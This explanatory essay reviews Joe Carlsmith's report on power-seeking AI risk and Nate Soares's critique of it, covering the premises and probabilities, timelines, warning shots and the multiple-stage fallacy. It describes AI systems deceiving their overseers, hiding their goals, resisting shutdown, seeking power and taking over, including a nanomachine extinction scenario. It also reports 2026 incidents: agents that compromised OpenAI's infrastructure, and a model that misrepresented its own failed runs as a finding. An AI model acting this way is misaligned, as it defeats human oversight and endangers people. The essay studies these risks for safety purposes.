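# Nate Soares's review of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

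## Carlsmith's report and its 5% estimate

An existential catastrophe is an event, such as human extinction, that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, in which people build AI agents more capable than themselves, some of those agents gain power that nobody meant them to have, and humans never get it back. He put the chance of this happening by 2070 at about 5%. Nate Soares responded in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He called the report clear and well-reasoned but considered its estimate "much too low", and gave his own as 77%.

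Carlsmith, who has a doctorate from Oxford, had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since the start of 2019, as he recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was a large grantmaker and a major funder of AI safety research. He wrote the report as part of its "Worldview Investigations" project but presented the conclusions as his own, not the institution's. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that studied how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its designers intend. By September 2021, the situation looked "incredibly grim" to MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to the institute's page on the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*.

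Carlsmith made the report public in April 2021. Soares wrote his comments between 2 and 13 September, according to MIRI, and they appeared on the forum LessWrong on 13 November, according to its mirror GreaterWrong (2021). The published version includes Carlsmith's replies between the paragraphs. It came out just before the Conversations, a series of chat logs in which MIRI researchers argued with outsiders about how hard AI alignment is. Rob Bensinger, who edited the series, lists the review in *2021 MIRI Conversations* as a related post rather than one of the logs. MIRI recommends it as a good distillation of its leadership's views. On 16 December 2021, Carlsmith posted *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), a collection of comments, including Soares's, that Open Philanthropy had solicited on his draft. The Conversations ran until the end of February 2022, when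 MIRI announced the last instalments in its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022).

### Which systems, and which failures

Carlsmith is concerned about AI systems that plan, have the wrong objectives, and work against the people trying to stop them. Most technology fails passively. A crashed plane stays where it fell, and nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, does not try to spread.

Carlsmith calls the systems in question APS systems, after three properties. An APS system has *advanced capability*, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It does *agentic planning*, which means it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It also has *strategic awareness*, meaning that its model is good enough to predict, about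 as well as a person could, what would happen if it acquired more computing power or tried to stop humans from switching it off. A thermostat does not plan at all. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, does plan in this sense, but its model covers only the game, so it has no strategic awareness. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar below "human-level AI" or superintelligence, and he accepted that some systems above it might not be very threatening.

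Misaligned behaviour is a narrower idea than malfunction. If an employee cleverly steals from the company, the theft is misaligned in Carlsmith's sense because it comes from the employee's objectives, not from a lack of skill, as a bad presentation would. Even misaligned behaviour can be fairly tame. Carlsmith imagines an AI that manages an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to town A and none to town B. People in town B may suffer badly, but humanity's future is not at risk. The danger is greater if the system hacks into extra computers to reroute power better, or resists when engineers try to remove it. Carlsmith calls this misaligned power-seeking, or "PS".

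A system is *practically PS-misaligned* if it would seek power in this way on inputs it will actually receive once it is in use. If the dishonest employee would steal only when the safe was open and nobody was around, he is not a problem in practice in an office where the manager always locks the safe. He becomes one if he moves to a branch with a careless manager, even though his character hasn't changed. Designers can therefore make an AI system safe in practice by improving its objectives, limiting its abilities or controlling its circumstances, and Carlsmith counts all three.

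Carlsmith uses a hypothesis called instrumental convergence to explain why a system with slightly wrong objectives would seek power. The hypothesis is that money, computing resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a planner that understands its situation will tend to pursue them. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, yet both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps. Carlsmith treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. For example, training might produce systems that never consider power-seeking plans, even when such plans would work. He thought achieving this would be "a delicate dance", since the system would have to keep overlooking something it was well placed to notice.

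### The six premises

Carlsmith breaks the path to catastrophe into six claims. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier claims being true. The last column below shows the running product.

| Claim (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
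| Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to develop than practically PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

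Carlsmith gave less argument for his 65% estimate on feasibility than for his other estimates. It was his own forecast, informed by work at Open Philanthropy, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%. Expert surveys were not much help because the answers varied so much with the question. Depending on the wording, the median expert in 2017 gave a better-than-30% or better-than-50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066, but only a 3% or 10% chance of "full automation of labor" by the same year.

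Carlsmith's main reason for expecting incentives to build APS systems is that they would be useful. Running a company or a research programme seems to require planning and a broad understanding of what is going on, so people will want machines that have both. He uses "incentives" loosely. If the cheapest way to make tables is out of flammable wood, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, whether or not anyone wants them to be flammable. So APS systems also count as incentivised if they are merely the cheapest systems to train, or if planning emerges in a large enough network without anyone intending it. He leaves a 20% chance that the incentives won't exist because he is suspicious of arguments that a given task *must* require a given ability. He noted that self-driving cars got by without much big-picture understanding, and collections of narrow tools might likewise handle most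 tasks.

Carlsmith found the claim about alignment the hardest to judge. He expected full alignment, meaning good behaviour on every physically possible input, to be very difficult, and gave two reasons in a talk at Harvard in March 2022. First, developers have to train on proxies, which stop matching the intended goal when a system optimises hard for them. A system that aims for a ten-out-of-ten rating from its human judge, for example, may learn to deceive the judge. Second, selecting for a result does not instil the desire for it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented condoms. However, the premise concerns alignment in practice, and Carlsmith was more hopeful about that. Heavy training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should expose many faults before release. The premise also requires the bad systems to look worth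 deploying. A system could look that way because it hides its aims, though Carlsmith thought this a fairly specific behaviour that people would be watching for. Others might be deployed because they are very profitable, or because a rival is about to release something similar.

Given all that, Carlsmith thought serious damage was more likely than not, at 65%. He expected many actors to have access to the technology, some of them reckless, and he was pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change as a precedent. He didn't go higher mainly because he expected warning shots, meaning failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from, and a trillion-dollar disaster would happen only if the world responded badly to them. He also thought companies and governments would have strong selfish reasons to avoid a mistake of that size.

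Carlsmith put the chance at 40% that failures causing a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, would grow into the disempowerment of everyone. He expected big accidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Those corrections could fail if capabilities rise too fast for people to learn from the accidents, or if safe systems cost so much more, or perform so much worse, that cautious developers fall behind. Misaligned systems might also behave well for years after deployment and wait for a better moment. The two 40% figures in his estimate keep the total low, and doubling both would quadruple it to about 20%.

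Carlsmith spent little time on the other 95%. He thinks it is a bad reason for optimism to hope that any sufficiently intelligent machine would come to value what is truly good, so that its rule might not be such a loss. A program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it gets smarter. He thinks humans should choose whether to share power with machines, but he does not claim that they must keep it forever.

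### How far Carlsmith trusted the number

Carlsmith called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to over 10%. When he assigned low-end and high-end probabilities to the report's six premises, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind that day. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the *Alignment Newsletter* in December 2021 that he got 3%, and on reflection closer to 4%. Shah used the same six premises, so the agreement is poor evidence that they are the right ones.

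The 5% is also a lower bound, even for the kind of catastrophe it describes, because AI systems could seize power without every premise holding. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, release a misaligned one by accident, or lose control of a system that falls short of the APS definition. Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases. His estimate also excludes anything after 2070 and other dangers, such as people using obedient AI to do terrible things.

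Carlsmith also had doubts that suggested his estimate might be too high. The whole scenario seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and he thought visions of that type generally turn out wrong. He noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, who were heavily selected for worrying about it.

Carlsmith names three ways in which multiplying probabilities through many steps can mislead, and refers to Yudkowsky's name for the problem, the "multiple-stage fallacy". First, it is hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. A person estimating the odds of a trillion-dollar disaster should picture a world already full of tempting, misaligned systems, but may keep picturing the present one, which makes the steps look more independent than they are. Second, people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability,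 so each extra premise lowers the product whatever the facts. Third, the conclusion can be true even if some premise is false, so the product is only a lower bound on the conclusion's probability. It is disputed whether these biases distorted his estimate. Carlsmith replied in advance that using very few steps can also mislead, because it can hide how many things need to go wrong.

He did try squeezing it. An appendix restates the case in three premises:

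- APS systems become possible and financially feasible by 2070: 65%.
- Given that, practically PS-aligned systems are much more difficult to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy: 35%.
- Given both, misaligned systems that people deploy disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe: 20%.

The product is 4.55%, which again rounds to 5%. The alignment figure drops from 40% to 35% because the short version no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying. (The two figures are consistent if the chance without strong incentives is 15%, since 80% of 40% plus 20% of 15% is 35%.) Carlsmith also reversed the argument, estimating at each step how likely things were to be fine, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding this sort of catastrophe. He doubted that these exercises did much to remove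 bias, because he was already used to thinking in six premises. Soares, who was not, used the three-premise version for his own estimate.

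## Why Soares put the risk at 77% or more

Soares used Carlsmith's three-premise version of the argument and gave an 85% chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070. He put 95% on aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would be tempted to deploy, and 95% on the misaligned ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 77%. Of the remaining 23 percentage points, 15 come from worlds where nobody can build such systems by 2070, and he wrote in his *Comments* that most of his hope lay there. If somebody can build them, his figures imply about a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

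Soares thought even 77% was a bit low. He had picked the numbers quickly, and he expected that some catastrophes could happen without all the premises being true, mainly because someone might deploy a misaligned system by accident. He also guessed the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises, to the nearest 5%, and got 69% overall. He had expected the longer list to give a lower figure, which he attributed to the multiple-stage fallacy.

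| Claim | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.31 | 10% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 1.25 | 9% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 2.25 | 31% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 1.46 | 15% |
| Disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 95% | 2.38 | 33% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 | 2% |
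| All six | 5.1% | 69% | 13.4 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the six ratios multiply to give the thirteen-fold gap. Alignment and disempowerment account for about two-thirds of the gap. Adopting only Soares's timelines would have raised Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 6.7%, while adopting only Soares's figures for alignment and disempowerment would have raised it to about 27%.

### What Soares was afraid of

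The table is a rough comparison because Soares used his own concept of AI worth worrying about instead of Carlsmith's definition of an APS system. He meant AI capable of "long and deep cognitive chains, sufficient for accessing the Scary Stuff". Carlsmith asked what the scary stuff was, and Soares thought nanotechnology, biotechnology, unlimited hacking, direct hacking of human minds and unknown exploits in physics were easily enough for his argument. Carlsmith found takeover stories harder to tell if an AI lacked technologies like these and had only persuasion, economic output or captured conventional weapons.

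Soares called his concept broader than Carlsmith's. It doesn't require strategic awareness, and it counts more things as planning. But it requires a lot of raw ability, whereas Carlsmith's definition requires only that a system beat the best humans at some set of powerful tasks. Soares's 85% was therefore probably for a harder target than Carlsmith's 65%, which would mean they disagreed about timelines more than the table shows. Using his own concept also raises Soares's later figures, since a more capable system is more likely to do serious damage. He acknowledged that this might explain part of the disagreement.

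Soares used a protein example to explain what he meant by planning. Suppose engineers train a model to predict the position of every atom in an enzyme. Most of the model's effort will go to atoms deep inside the molecule, though only a few at the binding site matter to someone designing a protein factory. A system that can design a working factory has to focus on what affects the result. Soares called that planning, even if the system only prints schematics for humans to build.

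Carlsmith was sympathetic, but he wondered whether planning of this kind always leads to power-seeking. Squirrels bury nuts for the winter without doing everything else that might help them survive it. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, carries out clever plans in the game that would not carry over to anything else. If systems that rigid could produce nanotechnology, the argument from instrumental convergence would not apply to them. Soares agreed that producing nanotechnology with such systems would be the best way anyone currently knew of to save the world, but he didn't expect it to work.

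Soares's argument relied on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to overpower all opposition. He thought the main obstacle to an AI gaining such a lead is the quality of its thinking, since it could get factories and money later. His example was a swarm of nanomachines that spreads unnoticed into every human bloodstream and then kills everyone at once. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins inside cells, are already abundant, so an AI that had mastered protein folding would have machinery to work with. It could get money anonymously over the internet and pay strangers to do the laboratory work.

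He also expected the power of thought to rise in jumps. Getting 90% of the way through the reasoning behind a nanomachine does not give you a machine with 90% of the effect. He could do a lot with 100,000 hours of trained software engineers' time that he could not do with a million hours of six-year-olds' time. (A commenter pointed out that you could spend 200,000 of those hours raising a child to be an engineer and still have 800,000 left.)

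Carlsmith doubted the point about nanomachines, since Microsoft Word improved steadily and the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet. He found the point about engineers more persuasive. He could imagine that a model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) would think so much better that its capability rose sharply.

### Timelines

Soares based his 85% largely on how the field looked in 2021. Fifteen years earlier, people had said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was far off because AI couldn't recognise images, play Go or write simple programs. AI had since overcome nearly all of those obstacles, and people struggled to name new ones. He allowed that good programming and good theorem proving might still be missing, but he thought they were "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already". He wouldn't have been shocked to learn that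 some group was either two or twenty years from the brink. He considered Cotra's forecasting model conservative, partly because he didn't think human-level intelligence would need human-level computing power.

Carlsmith replied that decades of good progress can still leave most of the work undone. For example, neuroscience had advanced for more than fifty years, and he thought it plausible that researchers were less than halfway to emulating a human brain. He also pointed to the huge number of ordinary tasks that AI could not do. To believe that AI would learn to do all of them just before AGI, Soares had to assume that machines would take over human mental work nearly all at once. In Cotra's picture, AI masters short tasks well before long ones. Soares conceded that he had exaggerated slightly, but he was still willing to say that certain kinds of theorem proving would come just before the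 end.

AI has since become very good at mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released new results from an internal model, many with formal proofs, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The newsletter Latent Space reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was saying AGI had arrived.

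Office work has been harder to automate. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model can produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the next round, including the two newer models, met the standard for employees.

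OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found similar unevenness in how well agents performed for the company's own researchers. In October, agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The Rundown AI noted that some of the improvement may reflect better choices about what to delegate. Success also depended heavily on the type of task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes the same pattern more generally in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It expects the length of task that AI can handle to vary by several orders of magnitude across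 economically valuable work.

Carlsmith was closer on the order of events. AI became excellent at proving theorems while it was still running pilot experiments badly, and agents do better on short tasks than on long ones. But Soares looks closer on the odds. The success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and 2070 is still 44 years away, so the remaining failures don't reassure me much.

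Another way to test Soares's model is to check his claim that once AI could contribute significantly to AI research, the world would be "squarely in the endgame", which might last three months or three years. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude provided some of the ratings behind that estimate. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. If this much help from AI counts as a significant contribution, the endgame Soares described has already begun.

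### Alignment in time

Soares thought humanity would fail at alignment if it took longer than the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable AI and someone deploying one, which could happen even if alignment was not extraordinarily difficult. He compared the hope that alignment would turn out easy to the hope that "maybe my code won't have bugs". He thought that making an AI that deferred to humans "all the way down" would take a mastery of its inner workings that nobody was close to having.

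Soares expected developers to behave badly under pressure. He thought the future would resemble *Catch-22*, with everybody fumbling, more than *Saving Private Ryan*. In one scene he imagined, an AI is drawing up plans to kill everyone, and its developers retrain it until the plans no longer appear. Critics warn that the training has changed only what the diagnostic tools detect, but the project goes ahead anyway. In another, a team knows its system is unsafe but deploys it because a government has stolen a copy and is being even more reckless.

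Carlsmith found the stolen copy easy to imagine but was less convinced by the retraining scene. He thought that if the head of an AI company saw a literal plan for killing all humans, the reaction would be much bigger than another round of training, though he was less sure about subtler signs. He also expected a longer interval, by default years of work with systems advanced enough to teach researchers something about the real problem, with AI tools helping more and more. The image of someone pressing one big red button and hoping for the best seemed misleading to him. He expected developers to deploy systems in limited settings, see what went wrong and take away access when necessary.

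Carlsmith also left some room for alignment being easy, since AI systems might "just do what you train them to do". Soares had cited the example of humans using condoms even though evolution selected them for reproduction. But no one was guiding evolution to prevent that outcome, whereas AI developers can watch for similar failures.

Neither man offered a decisive argument on this point. One reader complained in the comments that Soares had missed a chance to show that the kind of systems people will actually build are very likely to acquire the wrong goals. The reader added that if the question is that hard to settle, nobody should be very confident of disaster. I think that is a fair objection to a figure of 90% or 95%, but a much weaker objection to being worried.

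An incident at OpenAI in 2026 is relevant to both predictions. On 20 July the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It shut down the service that ran the training environments and later resumed some of the work under tighter security. It kept reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, paused for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. More restrictions followed in August, after tests of its Astra model.

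This is the sort of experience Carlsmith had in mind. People caught real agents misbehaving and responded by restricting the agents' circumstances as well as their training. But the agents had already got into the infrastructure, and the pause lasted only two weeks. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Tighter security can contain a system without changing what it would do given the chance, so the episode is little evidence of whether OpenAI fixed the underlying behaviour or only made it harder to carry out.

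### Warning shots

The largest disagreement in the table is over whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into the loss of everything. Carlsmith hoped the world would respond in time. Soares doubted it would get the chance, because he thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He thought developers might spend a long time moving an AI from the level of a rat to that of a monkey in some field, then pass through the dangerous middle range "in a weekend".

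Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and was already thinking of revising his disempowerment figure to reflect it. But Soares had also granted that an AI most of the way to world-saving nanotechnology could do "a lot of cool things". A misaligned system at the same stage could presumably do a lot of harm, which would make the middle range wider than he suggested.

Soares also expected people to waste any warning they got. He called Covid a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics and asked whether the world would now stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. His prediction was "lol no. Not even close." Only a handful of academics wanted that research, whereas huge businesses would defend AI. After an accident, he thought, people would say that the system had made a mistake only because it was too stupid, and would build a smarter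 one.

Carlsmith found the comparison with gain-of-function research "fairly compelling", but he had examples of his own. The nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did far less damage than Covid and still provoked a strong reaction. Carlsmith cites a cost of about $770 billion for Chernobyl in his report, against about $16 trillion for Covid in the United States alone. Nuclear power had large commercial interests behind it too, so money does not always win. (Countries that gave up reactors could burn coal or gas instead, however, and a company that gives up advanced AI may have no such substitute.)

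He then described a disaster that he thought would change minds. In it, a rogue AI crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon, and humans stop it only by turning off the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He could readily imagine research bans afterwards, and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought an AI was very unlikely to fall within the narrow range of ability where it could do that much damage and still be stopped.

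His bet on gain-of-function research has held up fairly well. Soares had asked whether the research would stop "conclusively, world-wide". In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous work of this kind until they had a new policy, and to end funding for it in countries such as China and Iran. The order is a partial step, but it concerns American federal money and falls well short of a worldwide stop.

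No AI accident has caused close to a trillion dollars in damage, so the central disagreement remains untested. The response to OpenAI's summer troubles was mixed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Soares had imagined that the worried people inside a company would have little influence, but a chief scientist has plenty. Yet that same holiday weekend, OpenAI published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its research.

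### Soares's position since 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like present methods and understanding to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at almost every mental task. They want governments to agree on an international halt.

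The book does not commit to a date for AGI. In 2021 most of Soares's hope came from the chance that AGI would arrive later than he expected, and he told Carlsmith he would give much better odds if it came after 2070. According to the book's argument, a delay helps only if people use it to learn far more about how AI works or to make sure that nobody builds AGI.

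## Does multiplying premises make the estimate too low?

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's method. He suspected that the 5% estimate came less from Carlsmith's views about AI than from multiplying many middling probabilities. Yudkowsky had described this multiple-stage fallacy in 2016, and his main example came from American politics.

### A 2% chance for Donald Trump

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2%. He listed six stages, from an early free-for-all, through Iowa and New Hampshire, to a possible fight at the party convention. He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, as quoted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015). Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

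By March 2016 Trump had survived four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would survive the other two, but Yudkowsky pointed out in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky allowed that a low estimate might have been reasonable in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. The 25% was a mistake because, after surviving four stages that Silver considered even bets, Trump was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and his odds in the remaining stages should have gone up.

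The market price corresponds to roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates, followed by an 80% chance of winning the convention. Yudkowsky thought numbers like these would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up, especially to people who had read about overconfidence. But a forecaster who won't use probabilities this high can make anything look improbable by adding stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Trump never had to win a convention fight, Silver's last stage, because he had won enough delegates to avoid one.

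Silver later decided he had made a mistake. In May 2016 he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been fine, according to the MetaFilter thread *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016). He explained that the early forecasts were not based on a statistical model, as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump* reports. A modest increase at each stage, from 50% to 70%, would have raised the product to 12%, which is within his revised range.

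The New England Complex Systems Institute's *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* criticises Silver for treating the stages as independent, and points out that every candidate faces difficulties. If each of the 17 major candidates had needed to win six coin tosses, their chances would have added up to only 27%, even though the party was going to nominate someone.

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on whether cryonics (being frozen at death and later revived) would work for him. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. He also didn't think he had missed an important alternative route. His model assumed that people would scan his brain and simulate it, and he gave physical revival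 less than a 0.1% chance. He conceded that his first version had so many catch-all entries for "other" problems that these alone came to a 75% chance of failure, but he had since corrected this.

Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses estimate how many potential customers will buy something by multiplying the rates at each step, and he said this works much better than guessing the total. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a veteran of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

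But a business can measure what fraction of the people who reach the checkout go on to pay, and that fraction already reflects what sort of person gets that far. Carlsmith had no records of past worlds that built APS systems, so he had to imagine his conditional probabilities, which is the step where Yudkowsky thought people go wrong.

### How a shared cause changes the product

There is nothing wrong with the multiplication itself. For any three events,

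P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This equation is exact for any number of steps. One commenter on the dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that such equations are false. They say the real errors are treating optional steps as required and failing to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened.

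Imagining that the earlier steps have already happened matters most when the steps share a hidden cause. Suppose half of all possible worlds are fragile, and each of three bad steps has a 90% chance of happening there. In the other half, the sturdy worlds, each step has a 10% chance. Nobody knows which kind of world they live in, so each step taken alone has a 50% chance.

| Step | Chance taken alone | Chance given the earlier steps |
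|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 82% |
| Third | 50% | 89% |
| All three | 12.5% | 36.5% |

The first step happens nine times as often in fragile worlds as in sturdy ones. Once it has happened, there is a 90% chance that the world is fragile, so the chance of the second step is 90% of 90% plus 10% of 10%, or 82%. After two bad steps the world is almost certainly fragile, and the chance of a third is 89%. Someone who keeps writing 50% is ignoring what the earlier steps show about the world. The error is much larger with six steps, where the chance that all of them happen is 27% but multiplying six 50% estimates gives 1.6%.

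Carlsmith suggested three things that could play this part in his own argument: AI capabilities might take off quickly and be concentrated in a few groups, civilisation might be generally incompetent, or Yudkowsky might be right about most things. He saw little real-world connection between how hard alignment is and when AI arrives, or how well people respond to it. He thought that if those premises are correlated, it is mainly because the same people turn out to be right or wrong about all of them.

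*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) expands on this point. According to the post, forecasters usually break a question into stages because somebody disagrees with them. If the early stages turn out as the other person expected, that is evidence for that person's whole worldview, including parts the forecaster never understood. The post compares this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for that bet are unrelated to the earlier bets.

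But correlation doesn't always push the later numbers up. Carlsmith gives 40% to his fifth premise, that a trillion-dollar disaster grows until humans lose control. A disaster on that scale would suggest that people had ignored earlier warnings, which makes the premise more likely. But it would also be the strongest warning yet, which makes the premise less likely. Whether 40% is too low depends on which effect is stronger, and we can't work that out mathematically.

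### Which side has to win every toss

In his *Comments*, Soares argued that if a forecaster tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about every step, the answer tends towards 1 in 2^n, where n is the number of steps. That is about 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for the three-premise version. Carlsmith's 5% estimate lies between the two, and Soares worried that it was mostly a product of the format.

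Carlsmith had also reversed the argument and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but this did not reassure Soares. In the reversed version, humanity avoids catastrophe if *any* premise fails. Probabilities near 50% therefore push the chance of avoiding it towards 63/64 with six premises and 7/8 with three, which is equivalent to a 1/64 or 1/8 chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith replied that he had meant the reversal to address a different bias, people's habit of giving low probabilities to whatever claim is in front of them because scepticism seems virtuous.

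Soares thought a better check was to write a *conjunctive* argument for survival. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said the numbers weren't his own. He argued that the same modest person could estimate a 5% or a 77.5% chance of doom, depending on whether doom or survival is the outcome that requires every premise to hold.

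In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares wrote that most possible outcomes are ruinous, and he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. Some people had thought he meant that catastrophe was a narrow target that humanity would somehow hit. To survive, he argued, humanity needs a workable plan and a leading organisation with enough time to carry it out. Researchers must also foresee every lethal problem, and the organisation must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure.

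Soares saw that this left him open to his own objection, because a long list of requirements can push the estimated chance of survival towards zero just as easily as a long list of premises can push down the estimated chance of doom. He agreed that the requirements are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. His estimate of survival therefore couldn't fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence, however long the list. He didn't think that chance was large, and cited the American government's response to Covid. His position is consistent, but his pessimism comes from his low opinion of human institutions, not from the number of requirements.

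The characters in *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* have the same argument. The pessimist says that two dozen things will change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that humans won't get all of them right first time. The optimist replies that if each of 24 steps has a 95% chance of going well, there is only a 29% chance that they all will. For a 90% chance overall, each step would need a 99.6% chance, which sounds absurdly confident. But image generators had to learn hands, birds and pleasing colours, and the length of that list didn't make them fail, because the problems weren't really separate.

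*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* observes that listing routes to an outcome can also distort an estimate. If you add up many routes and slightly overestimate the probability of each, the total will be too high.

### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith thought some claims really are conjunctive, such as a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who refuses to split that prediction into parts will overestimate its probability. Carlsmith thought the skill is to find how many separate claims an argument contains and use that many premises. If something drives several steps at once, it should be a premise itself. In Trump's case, Silver could have first estimated how likely Trump was to be a very effective campaigner, then used that to estimate the other steps.

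By that standard, he thought the case for AI risk needed at least about three premises. AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it and die as a result. A reasonable person can be unsure about each for different reasons. He also doubted that his own list of premises missed much. Nearly any story of AI catastrophe includes disempowerment and huge damage, and the exceptions he could think of didn't seem to account for more than half of the total risk.

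In reply to Soares's survival argument, Carlsmith said that humanity doesn't strictly need all three conditions. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If people had a 30% chance of surviving when one or more of the conditions failed, the overall chance of survival in Soares's example would roughly double, from 22.5% to 46%. Carlsmith countered with a two-step argument of his own, which estimates the chance of AGI by 2070 and then the chance that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what follows.

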